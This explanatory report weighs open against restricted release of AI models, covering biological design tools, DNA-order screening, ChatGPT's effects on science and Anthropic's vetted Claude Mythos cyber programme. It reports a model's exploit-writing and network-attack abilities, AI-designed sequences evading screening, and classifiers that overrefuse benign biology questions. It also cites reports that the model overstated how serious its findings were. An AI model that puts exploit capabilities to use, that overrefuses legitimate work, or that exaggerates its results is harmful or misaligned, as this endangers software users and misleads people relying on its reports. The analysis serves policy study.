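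Vetting would be harder to apply across the field. Universities make most of the tools, and a small research group that publishes its code for free may be unable to run a secure service and investigate applicants. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely through a hosted interface. Vetting also comes too late for the red-rated tools that are already open source. The Frontier Model Forum adds that AI agents may become able to use published research to reproduce some of a restricted tool's functions, which would shorten how long any restriction remains effective.

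Another possibility is to control the small amount of data that would be most useful for harm. Epoch AI thinks that biological models are limited more by a lack of good data than by a lack of computing power, and the National Academies' committee treats new datasets as the first sign of a coming capability. If nobody can train a dangerous model without a particular kind of data, restricting that data early could be more effective than restricting each model later. Most biological data could remain open, including the protein structures AlphaFold depended on.

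But the committee also recommends more public datasets and more research on infectious agents. Measurements of how a virus changes to infect people could help both vaccine developers and attackers. Before such data is published, somebody would have to decide which laboratories may see it, as with model weights.

A decision about one widely used base model can affect dozens of later tools, which gives its developers particular influence. About one in five of the models that Epoch AI surveyed is an adaptation of an earlier one, and 58 of them build on a single family of protein models, ESM-2.

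### Screening DNA orders

Anyone who designs a sequence on a computer still has to turn it into physical DNA. Most laboratories order DNA from specialist companies, and some make it themselves with benchtop synthesisers. According to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, a supplier that screens orders compares each sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks whether the customer seems suspicious, and then fills, delays or rejects the order.

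Screening applies to a dangerous sequence whether it came from an open model, a stolen one or a textbook, so it can reduce the added risk of releasing a design model without restricting the model. Many large suppliers already screen voluntarily, but suppliers that don't screen have lower costs, and a malicious customer can order from them instead. In a June 2026 open letter, AI companies, biotechnology companies and scientists asked Congress to make screening compulsory. The signatories included Hassabis, Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

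On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a national DNA screening policy that takes full effect in October 2027. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, people who receive federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA and synthesisers from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, verify their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New synthesisers must block any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

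The earlier American framework relied largely on suppliers' own statements that they complied. Under the new policy, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, will set standards and test the screening systems. Drew Endy of Stanford considers this real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a report in *Science*. Endy also noted that NIST has a lot to do in a short time and may not get the money for it.

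The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes it will push suppliers to screen all their customers, but nothing requires them to. NTI wants Congress to extend the rules to every supplier, and bills in both chambers would be a first step. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that synthesisers already in laboratories are not covered, and that researchers can alter DNA without ordering a new sequence.

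Foreign suppliers create another gap in screening. About 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk, and a customer turned down by an American company may be able to order from a foreign one. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, is more hopeful, because foreign suppliers that want American customers would have to meet American requirements, so the rules could spread without a treaty. Britain, the European Union and New Zealand are working on similar measures.

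Design models may also weaken screening, because a new sequence can behave like a dangerous one without closely resembling it. The National Academies' committee warned in 2025 that AI-designed toxins might evade existing checks. The Frontier Model Forum reports that updated systems now detect some redesigned sequences, though suppliers will have to keep improving them as design models improve. NTI wants NIST to include AI-designed sequences in its tests. Screening is therefore a useful second defence, but not reliable enough to make every model safe to release.

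### What the precautions cost scientists

Each of these measures also burdens people who intend no harm. Esvelt, who supports the new screening policy, expects it to create a huge amount of work for biosafety officers at research institutions. One researcher's violation can count against a whole university, which gives administrators a reason to be stricter than the rules require. Supporters can reply that suppliers do most of the screening, and that a laboratory already buying from a careful supplier may need to change little. The burden on honest researchers also depends on how often suppliers delay harmless orders, which the government could measure and publish.

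A more serious problem is that vetting could exclude scientists outside well-known institutions. The self-taught Karagöl brothers would probably have struggled to qualify for AlphaFold if DeepMind had admitted only established laboratories. Scientists in poorer countries could also be turned away, because American or British reviewers may be less familiar with their institutions. A fairer scheme would assess a person's project and identity without requiring a famous employer, pay for the reviews from public funds, and let applicants appeal. It would also apply to few tools, since RAND and its partner gave the red rating to only 13 of the 57 most advanced tools.

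Safeguards in general models can also exclude people by refusing ordinary questions about biology. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* acknowledges that most use of AI in biology is legitimate, and presents a test that measures both whether models help with dangerous requests and whether they refuse harmless ones. A developer that reports only the results for dangerous requests can make its model look safer by having it refuse virologists' legitimate questions.

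Some scientists also object that the drawbacks of restriction are certain while the danger is speculative. The Congressional Research Service notes that many AI-generated designs may not work and so may present no risk. This objection is a good argument against restricting every biological model, and the National Academies' if-then strategy addresses it by tying restrictions to evidence of a capability. The objection is a weaker argument for openly releasing a particular high-risk model, because the developer could not withdraw the weights if the evidence changed.

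Gronvall supports screening but thinks governments should spend more on vaccines, hospital readiness and other pandemic preparations. These measures would help against both natural and deliberate outbreaks, and they do not require anyone to decide which scientists to trust.

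## ChatGPT: what public release gave science and what it cost

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and scientists began using it along with everyone else. It could help with almost anything people could put into words, whereas a model that writes DNA is useful mainly to biologists. ChatGPT is the main example of a developer giving the public a general-purpose model. Its success started the commercial race that, in Hassabis's view, ended any chance of keeping general AI in the laboratory.

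ChatGPT was a hosted service, like the earlier model GPT-3, which software developers could use from 2020. For ChatGPT, OpenAI added further training in conversation, a simple chat window and free access.

### The case for releasing models in steps

OpenAI calls its policy iterative deployment. It releases a model, learns from how people use it, and applies the lessons to the next one. *How we think about safety and alignment* bases this policy on OpenAI's current view that AI will develop as a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, in which the faults and misuses of one model are a good guide to those of the next. If a transformative system instead arrived suddenly after a series of harmless ones, developers could learn little from the harmless ones and could only practise being cautious, as OpenAI says it did with GPT-2.

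Users find faults that testers miss. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give several examples in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. An early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected people to exchange more than a handful of messages. Google seems never to have tested its Gemini image generator on historical figures.

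A more serious example is a tool from the company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in internal tests, but one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis, so the test records already indicated which patients had it. In hospitals, the tool missed two thirds of cases. Real use exposed the fault, but patients were at risk until doctors discovered it.

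Another argument is that people need time to adjust. OpenAI says in *Our approach to AI safety* that first-hand experience of its tools has helped bring more people into the debate about them. Hassabis also sees an advantage in small steps. He estimates that the AI the public uses is only three to six months behind what the laboratories have, according to Financial Express.

Public release also lets millions of people try uses that no laboratory would choose. For example, in *A Second Industrial Enlightenment*, the blogger cpwalker cites a January 2026 New Scientist report that amateurs using AI had surprised professionals by making progress on long-standing mathematical problems. A committee allocating a scarce model to promising projects would have had little reason to pick these amateurs.

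Finally, sales of a popular product can fund the company's next model. Training a leading general model costs far more than an ordinary research grant covers. But a company with paying customers has to satisfy them, and their needs may influence what its scientists work on.

### Objections to OpenAI's account

Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, accused the company of rewriting its history in its explanation of iterative deployment. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought the new account subtly favoured releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. OpenAI also draws too sharp a contrast with GPT-2. Its caution with that model in 2019 was an early form of iterative deployment, because the company released it in four steps and studied the effects along the way.

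OpenAI says that if a model's risks became unacceptable, it might test the model in a controlled setting, limit it to trusted users, or release what the model develops instead of the model.

Developers can also learn from use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes the limited internal use of a model trained to work on long tasks. The model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had not covered. The company paused access, developed new tests and monitoring based on those failures, and then restored limited access. OpenAI presents this as support for iterative deployment, but it supports only part of the argument, because it shows both that use can reveal what tests miss and that at least some of this use can take place inside the company.

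The argument for releasing models to learn from their use is also stronger for hosted models than for open-weight models, because a developer learns much less from copies it cannot monitor.

### Slow adoption and fast misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor make a broader case for wide access. They call AI a normal technology, meaning one like electricity or the internet, whose effects may be enormous but depend on how people and institutions adopt it. Researchers can invent a method quickly, but companies then have to build products around it, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric power did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central generating station, because factory owners had to redesign their factories before gaining much from it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

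If adoption is this slow, society has time to adapt after a release. But Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026) that slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. An attacker can cause harm without waiting for a large organisation to adopt the technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor wrote their 2026 essay in response to the journalist Derek Thompson. He finds their view of the economy persuasive but thinks AI's unpredictable dangers justify stronger government action, including limits on what companies may release. Narayanan and Kapoor object that such limits would deprive the public of useful tools to stop a few criminals, and would gain a few months at most before other models caught up. They prefer resilience, which means making society better able to withstand attacks from any source,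 for example by paying people to report software flaws and screening DNA orders.

Their best evidence comes from computer security. For years, freely available programs have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and defenders use them routinely. Encryption is another example. The American government tried to restrict it but eventually relaxed the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also argues that strict limits on access would be ineffective and would damage freedom.

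These arguments are mainly about government restrictions, and they are weaker against a company that delays a release while defenders prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor say that testing models before release could give defenders useful time. They also concede that the early internet gave attackers a temporary advantage, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended now. Resilience requires governments to spend money and coordinate many organisations, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the United States has not done this well. A few months' delay is therefore worth more if somebody uses it to strengthen those defences.

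### More papers, and less reliable signs of quality

The best evidence on how ChatGPT and similar models affected scientists' output comes from Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*. They studied 2.1 million preprints (papers posted online before a journal has accepted them) from January 2018 to June 2024. The preprints came from arXiv, which mainly covers physics, mathematics and computing; bioRxiv, which covers biology; and SSRN, which mainly covers social science and law.

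To detect AI-assisted writing, Kusumegi and colleagues had a language model rewrite abstracts written before ChatGPT, measured how the word choice changed, and looked for the same changes in later abstracts. They counted an author as an adopter from the first paper that showed these changes. They then compared how many papers adopters and similar non-adopters posted before and after that date, leaving out core AI research because it was already growing quickly.

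Adoption was associated with 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. At the arXiv rate, a researcher who would otherwise have posted three papers would post about four. The increase was largest for scientists who probably write in a second language. It ranged from 43.0% on arXiv to 89.3% on bioRxiv for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, compared with 23.7% to 46.2% for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Names and workplaces are a crude guide to a person's first language, but the pattern fits the idea that ChatGPT made writing in English easier.

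The study does not prove that the models caused the increase, as Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge. As in the study of AlphaFold adopters, researchers may have started using the models just as a productive period began. Someone who posts many papers also gives the software more chances to find signs of AI. Kusumegi and colleagues add that their method almost certainly misses authors who heavily edited the AI's text.

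More papers do not necessarily mean more science. Kusumegi and colleagues measured writing complexity, using sentence length and syllables per word, and checked which preprints since 2023 had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal or conference by June 2024. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication among papers without signs of AI use, but a lower chance among AI-assisted papers. The same reversal appeared in reviewers' scores for the 7,243 papers submitted to a large machine-learning conference, so slow publication alone does not explain it.

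The detection software may explain part of the reversal. It is more likely to miss people who carefully revise the AI's text, so the papers it detects may come disproportionately from careless authors. Even so, polished writing has become a poor guide to quality for editors with many submissions. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that if editors rely more on an author's reputation or university, scientists outside the usual centres could lose some of the benefit.

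Language models could add considerably to reviewers' work. If half of all authors adopted them and each wrote 36% more papers, total submissions would rise by 18%, and the same number of reviewers would have to assess them. *AI in scientific publishing* (2026), an article in *Science*, argues that careful human checking of AI-generated papers is already causing bottlenecks and making publication slower and more expensive. AI might eventually help with the checking. Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, hopes to find out whether language models can identify the more rigorous papers, according to AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026).

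The study also found a benefit to readers. In February 2023, Microsoft added AI chat to its search engine, Bing. Using records of 246 million views and downloads, Kusumegi and colleagues compared what people found on arXiv through Bing and through Google, before and after the change. Bing users became 26.3% more likely to open books, and moved towards newer and less-cited papers. Authors who adopted language models also cited somewhat newer work, and showed no tendency to favour already famous papers. The citation results cover only references the researchers confirmed were real. De Vaan's team is studying invented references separately, so the full effect on citation accuracy remains unknown.

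### Whether AI narrows research

Wider reading does not necessarily lead scientists to study a wider range of subjects. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, Hao, Xu and colleagues analysed 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences, published between 1980 and 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI methods and found about 311,000, or 0.75% of the total.

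Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. Junior researchers who used it took an average of 7.3 years to lead a project, compared with 8.7 years for the others. Projects that used AI had an average of two junior members instead of nearly three, which could mean fewer places for young scientists to learn.

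To measure how widely research ranged, Hao and colleagues converted each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They took equal-sized batches of AI papers and other papers, found the centre *c* of each batch, and measured how far its most distant paper was from that centre:

knowledge extent = max ‖*p<sub>i</sub>* − *c*‖

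Here *p<sub>i</sub>* is the position of paper *i*. The typical batch of AI papers had an extent 4.63% smaller than the typical batch of other papers. AI research also clustered more around certain topics, particularly those with plenty of data. Papers that cited the same AI paper cited each other 22% less often than papers that cited the same non-AI paper. Hao and colleagues interpret this as a sign that many scientists work near the same popular result without building on each other's work.

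The 4.63% figure compares AI papers with other papers. It does not mean that science as a whole has shrunk by that amount, since less than 1% of papers would be unlikely to have such a large effect. Hao and colleagues also cannot fully establish that AI caused the differences, because ambitious scientists or those in crowded fields may have adopted it first.

Most of the evidence also concerns methods older than ChatGPT, such as programs that classify images or find patterns in measurements. The results for recent language models are similar but preliminary. The study is therefore a better guide to what happens when scientists use AI to analyse data than when they use it to write or search.

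AlphaFold seems to have had the opposite effect. Hill and Stein found that basic research moved towards less-studied proteins after its release. Data availability may explain the difference. Ordinary AI methods work best on subjects where data already exist, while AlphaFold used a large archive of known protein structures to predict structures for proteins that had none. George Richardson (2026), in *AI and science are colliding. How will they fuse?*, suggests that other tools could do the same by making unfamiliar research less risky, for example in the search for new superconductors. Whether AI widens or narrows research may depend more on what a tool provides than on whether it is specialised or general.

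### Whether products displaced science at Google

Hassabis wanted developers to make many more systems like AlphaFold before releasing general ones. If the race that followed ChatGPT displaced that work, the loss should be visible at Google DeepMind, which had been the leading laboratory for it. But the company has steadily announced scientific systems since 2022, including these six besides AlphaFold 3.

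| System | Announced | Purpose | How Google shared it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense | 2023 | Predicting which genetic mutations cause disease | Predictions and code, but not the weights |
| GraphCast | 2023 | Forecasting the weather | Code and weights |
| GNoME | 2023 | Finding new crystals | About 380,000 predicted structures, but not the trained model |
| AI co-scientist | February 2025 | Proposing research hypotheses | Vetted access for research organisations |
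| AlphaEvolve | May 2025 | Discovering and improving algorithms | Published results, with early access for selected academics and later for cloud customers |
| AlphaGenome | June 2025 | Predicting the effects of changes in DNA | Hosted access for non-commercial research, then weights in January 2026 |

Google's scientific work therefore continued after the company entered the race, and some of it benefited from the race. AI co-scientist and AlphaEvolve are both built on Gemini, the general model that Google developed to compete with OpenAI. This also makes them harder to share than AlphaFold 2. DeepMind could publish AlphaFold 2 without giving away a commercial product, but publishing all of AlphaEvolve would mean publishing Gemini's weights.

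Staff moves are better evidence of displacement. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind dismantles its AlphaFold team as key authors leave for Anthropic*, which summarises a Financial Times investigation from July 2026, DeepMind had reassigned most of the researchers who wrote the original AlphaFold papers over the previous year. Nearly a quarter of the full-time employees among them had left. Kohli, the company's head of AI for science, said its strategy for nine years had been to give each project a concrete scientific goal, but that "The strategy has evolved." DeepMind now also builds Gemini systems to assist scientists and eventually automate parts of their work.

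Some of the AlphaFold researchers moved to Gemini projects. Others moved to enzyme design, nuclear fusion, genomics or Isomorphic, so many were still doing science. Counting the researchers in each group would show how much science lost to products. So would a record of how Google divided its computing power, but Google does not publish one.

John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold team and shared the Nobel Prize with Hassabis, is the clearest individual case. Before he announced his move to Anthropic in June 2026, Google had assigned him to AI coding tools as it tried to catch up with Anthropic and OpenAI in selling them to businesses. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* cites a Bloomberg report for his assignment. Jonas Adler, another AlphaFold researcher, moved to the same coding team and also chose to join Anthropic, as did their colleague Alexander Pritzel.

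Two other prominent departures in 2026 are weaker evidence of displacement. Noam Shazeer, who left for OpenAI, was already working on a product as co-lead of Gemini. David Silver, who led DeepMind's research on game-playing systems, left to found a company that pursues superintelligence through reinforcement learning.

The end of the AlphaFold team also has a less worrying explanation. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that scientists were not alarmed, because AlphaFold had largely completed its task and researchers elsewhere were already continuing the work. This explains the breakup better than it explains why a Nobel laureate in chemistry spent his last months at DeepMind on coding tools. Commercial competition did take some leading scientists away from science, but the evidence does not show that Google's scientific work declined overall.

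### What nobody can observe

A full comparison would require knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had never released ChatGPT. DeepMind might have built several more narrow systems, though nobody can know which ones. It might also have had less money and computing power, and no Gemini on which to base AlphaEvolve. Another company might have released a similar chatbot a few months later and started the same race. If so, OpenAI's decision mattered less than it seems.

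The same problem affects the evidence from publications. Researchers can compare scientists who adopted language models with those who did not, but both groups now submit to the same overloaded journals and compete for the same grants. The comparison overstates the benefit to science if adopters' extra papers delay everyone else's, and understates it if non-adopters learn from colleagues who use the models.

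Google could answer part of the question by using its internal records to show how many scientists and how much computing power it assigned to scientific projects before and after November 2022, and which projects it cancelled. Comparing these figures with those of research institutes that sell no chatbot would help separate the effects of the race from the general growth of interest in AI. But even a clear fall in Google's spending on science would not show what the missing projects would have discovered.

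### Judging a model's value in private

According to Hassabis, neither OpenAI nor DeepMind, which had an equivalent system in 2022, foresaw how useful people would find ChatGPT. Two of the best-informed groups therefore underestimated models they could test whenever they liked.

A developer that keeps a general model in the laboratory and chooses its problems relies on the same kind of judgment. Its staff may recognise an important problem in mathematics or biology, because experts have already identified many of them. They are less likely to guess that a scientist would value help with writing English, or that an amateur would use the model to make progress on an old mathematical puzzle. The people who would benefit from such uses cannot ask for access if they do not know the model has these capabilities.

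Developers can misjudge a model's danger as well as its usefulness. A developer that withholds a model because it underestimates the benefits can still release it later, though people lose those benefits in the meantime. But if it underestimates the danger and publishes the weights, it cannot take them back. If it hosts the model instead, it can withdraw the model later but cannot undo harm that has already occurred.

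Vetted access could reduce the first mistake if the developer chose a wide range of people and let them set their own tasks. A trial limited to leading specialists would teach the developer less, because they would probably share many of its assumptions. A few thousand teachers, nurses, programmers and scientists from different countries might have shown DeepMind in 2022 that people would find a chatbot useful even though it sometimes invented facts.

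## Claude Mythos Preview: a general model lent to selected defenders

In April 2026 Anthropic lent its general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 vetted organisations that build or maintain important software, but did not release it to the public. The model could find flaws in widely used software and work out how to exploit them. Anthropic wanted the organisations to repair these flaws before other people had a similar model.

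### What the model could do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker could use to crash it or take it over, and an exploit is a working attack that uses the flaw. Writing an exploit usually takes more skill than finding the flaw, and few people can do it.

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic tested this second skill. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found flaws in the Firefox browser, and its maker, Mozilla, had then patched them. Opus 4.6 turned these flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The test used a copy of one part of the browser without the sandbox that normally confines an attack to it, so these exploits alone would not have taken over an ordinary user's computer. In another test, on about a thousand open-source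 projects, Opus 4.6 never gained full control of a program, while Mythos Preview did so on ten targets.

One of the flaws had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine remotely. Anthropic ran the model on OpenBSD about a thousand times, for less than $20,000 in total, and found this flaw and several dozen other problems. Another flaw had been in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without catching it. Old flaws are not always dangerous, though, and Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit and did not rate it critical.

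The model also helped non-experts. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked it to find a serious vulnerability overnight and had a complete, working exploit in the morning. This is an anecdote from the developer, with no comparison group, but it describes a much larger uplift than the trial of laboratory novices found.

According to Carlini and colleagues, Mythos Preview's ability to attack software came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, which also made it better at repairing software. Anthropic did not train it specifically for attacks. A developer therefore can't easily build a general model that is excellent at programming but poor at hacking.

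Carlini and colleagues expect such models to help defenders more than attackers in the long run. They compare the models to older bug-finding programs, which also worried security experts at first but which defenders now use routinely. They worry about the transition, when attackers might use the new models faster than maintainers can repair decades of old code. Willison (2026), an independent developer, supported the decision in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, published the day Anthropic announced it.

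### Who received access

Anthropic's programme, Project Glasswing, had eleven outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks (Anthropic, *Project Glasswing*, 2026). More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software received access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to groups that look after open-source software.

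On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says the new group included suppliers of power, water, health care, communications and hardware, and that each had to meet security requirements before joining. The company looked for partners whose software could cause a catastrophe if an attack on it succeeded. It estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

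Anthropic also estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced cyber tools. If that means at least 200,000, its roughly 200 partners were at most one in a thousand of them. The programme's reach was wider than that ratio suggests, because a repair to Firefox or Linux protects everyone who installs it. But an organisation that writes its own software must be able to examine that software itself to get the same benefit.

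### From finding a flaw to fixing it

By late May, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities rated high or critical in their software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. Its May update, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), gives the most detailed figures for these projects.

| Open-source findings, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
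|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities that the model rated serious | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Valid | 1,587 (90.6% of those checked) |
| Valid and confirmed as serious | 1,094 (62.4% of those checked) |
| Serious vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 (14% of those reported) |

Six outside security firms did most of the checking. The 530 reported vulnerabilities are not all among the 1,094, because some maintainers asked to receive findings before they were checked. Anthropic had sent these maintainers 1,129 unchecked findings, including 175 that the model rated serious.

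The model was usually right that a flaw existed, but it often overstated how serious it was. Of the 1,587 valid findings, the reviewers judged 493, or 31%, to be less than serious. In April, Carlini and colleagues had reported that reviewers agreed exactly with the model's rating in 89% of 198 cases. The two samples may have contained different kinds of flaws, but the larger one gives less reason to rely on the ratings without human review.

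Patching became the bottleneck because most of the work after discovery still required people. A reviewer first had to reproduce the problem, check that nobody had already fixed it, and write a report. The maintainer then had to design and release a fix that did not break anything else, and users had to install it. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and they were already receiving large numbers of poor AI-generated bug reports. Some asked Anthropic to send its findings more slowly. Anthropic still had another 827 confirmed vulnerabilities to report.

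Anthropic gave two other reasons for the low number of patches. Maintainers customarily have 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and the update appeared only 45 days after the launch of Project Glasswing. Some maintainers also fix flaws without announcing it, so Anthropic may have missed their patches. The 14% is therefore an early count, not an estimate of how many flaws maintainers would eventually fix. Anthropic also reported that serious flaws took an average of two weeks to patch, which is probably too low because the average leaves out flaws that nobody has fixed yet.

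Organisations that pay staff to repair their own software did much better. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6 two versions earlier. Business customers of Claude Security, another Anthropic product, used Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Not all of these were serious, so the figure is not directly comparable with the 75. But Opus 4.7 was publicly available, which suggests that many defenders needed programmers' time more than they needed the strongest model.

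Releasing a patch puts anyone who is slow to install it at greater risk, because it shows attackers what was wrong with the old version. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview could turn known flaws into exploits without human help. If Project Glasswing gave defenders a few months' advantage, the value of that advantage depended on how many of them finished repairing their systems in that time.

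Some partners also used the model for other kinds of defence. At one bank, it helped staff detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls.

### Whether public models could find the same flaws

Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing its model as unusually powerful. In June the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) called the programme a "fantastic PR move" in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He found it strange that maintainers had patched so few of the flaws, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust results it would not publish in detail.

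Anthropic could not safely publish the details of flaws that nobody had fixed, so as a partial substitute it published cryptographic hashes of some of its reports. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and it is practically impossible to write a different file later that gives the same code. When Anthropic releases a report, readers can confirm that it existed in April. Until then, as Carlini and colleagues acknowledge, the file could be empty, and the hashes do not allow outsiders to judge the thousands of findings.

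But outsiders could test public models on the few flaws that Anthropic had described. AISLE, a security company with its own bug-finding system, reports one such test in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*. It gave the relevant pieces of code to eight models, and all eight detected one of Anthropic's leading examples, a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system. One was a small model that costs 11 cents per million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write).

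AISLE had made the task much easier by choosing the code. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions, one of which contains a serious flaw. A model that always recognises the flaw but also flags 5% of the harmless functions will raise about 500 false alarms for one real discovery. If it is tested only on the flawed function, it will appear perfect. AISLE then tried a more realistic task, and its *System Over Model* reports that the company's software, using similarly small models, also found the FreeBSD flaw without being told where to look.

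Other attempts had less clear results. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the blogger clearbluejar ran AISLE's software with two open-weight models on about 50 files. Both seemed to miss the flaw at first, but the blogger qualified that result after a further run. Vidoc Security used two public models, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, to look for several of the flaws Anthropic had described. It cleanly reproduced some, including the one in FreeBSD, but called the overall result mixed.

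These tests are good evidence that others besides Anthropic could find old flaws. They do not support the headline of The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*, because they mostly concern finding flaws rather than exploiting them. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues explained in May 2026, in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, that Anthropic's greatest concern had been the model's ability to turn vulnerabilities into parts of an attack and combine those parts into a complete attack. Carlini and colleagues had also said on the first day that public models were very good at finding vulnerabilities, and had urged defenders to start using them.

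Professional users of Mythos Preview were impressed but had reservations. XBOW, a company that tests clients' security by attacking it, found the model extremely good at examining source code but less good at confirming that an exploit worked. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that XBOW also thought the model sometimes exaggerated the practical importance of its findings, and that several companies got the best results when experienced researchers worked with it. An attacker without such experience may therefore gain less than Anthropic's story of the overnight exploit suggests.

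### How quickly a rival caught up

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out a whole attack on a simulated company network. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which would take a person about 20 hours. According to the Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in three of ten attempts, and no earlier model had ever succeeded. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. The model started with access to the network, faced no defenders, and was not penalized for setting off alarms. The Institute therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended company.

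When Anthropic announced the model, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release one with similar cyber abilities. On 30 April, 23 days later, the Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had completed the same attack in two of ten attempts. GPT-5.5 also did better than Mythos Preview on a range of shorter hacking tasks, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026).

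Anthropic then regained some of its lead. The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts, while GPT-5.5's result was now three of ten. With only ten attempts each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The newer version was also the first model to complete the Institute's other simulated network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

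Anthropic lost its exclusive position within weeks, when OpenAI's GPT-5.5 achieved results similar to Mythos's. Attackers still had to get past OpenAI's safeguards or Anthropic's vetting. The public versions of OpenAI's models had strict safeguards, and only vetted defenders could use versions with fewer. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes that some sceptics cite GPT-5.5's results as a reason not to worry so much about Mythos, but those results don't show that attackers had the capability.

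An attacker could also try to use a partner's access. Project Glasswing included about 200 organisations, and Anthropic had to rely on each one to protect its own accounts. In June, The Verge (2026) described the programme as "not entirely watertight". That remark is a reason to ask for details of any breach, but it does not by itself prove that an outsider used the model.

### One model in two versions

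On 9 June, 63 days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a new model with safeguards, to the public. It also gave existing Glasswing partners access to Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cyber safeguards. OpenAI had taken more than four times as long to release the full version of GPT-2 after announcing it.

Fable 5's safeguards rely on classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor requests. They cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to train a rival model on Fable 5's answers. If a user asks for help breaking into a server, for example, the classifiers should detect this and pass the request to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and the user is told about the switch. Scores reported by The Decoder give a sense of how much capability the user loses in cybersecurity. Mythos 5 scored 78% on ExploitBench, a test of writing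 exploits, and Opus 4.8 scored 40%.

More than 95% of sessions involved no change of model, according to Anthropic, but the rate differed greatly between users. Someone writing advertisements might never encounter the safeguards, while a biologist would encounter them constantly, because Anthropic initially diverted most requests about biology and chemistry.

A week before this release, Anthropic had written that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet made safeguards strong and precise enough for such a model. Fable 5's safeguards seem to have met the requirement for strength better than the one for precision. They can be strong because they block broadly, which means they also block many harmless requests. The company admitted this and said it had chosen to release the model sooner with overly broad safeguards.

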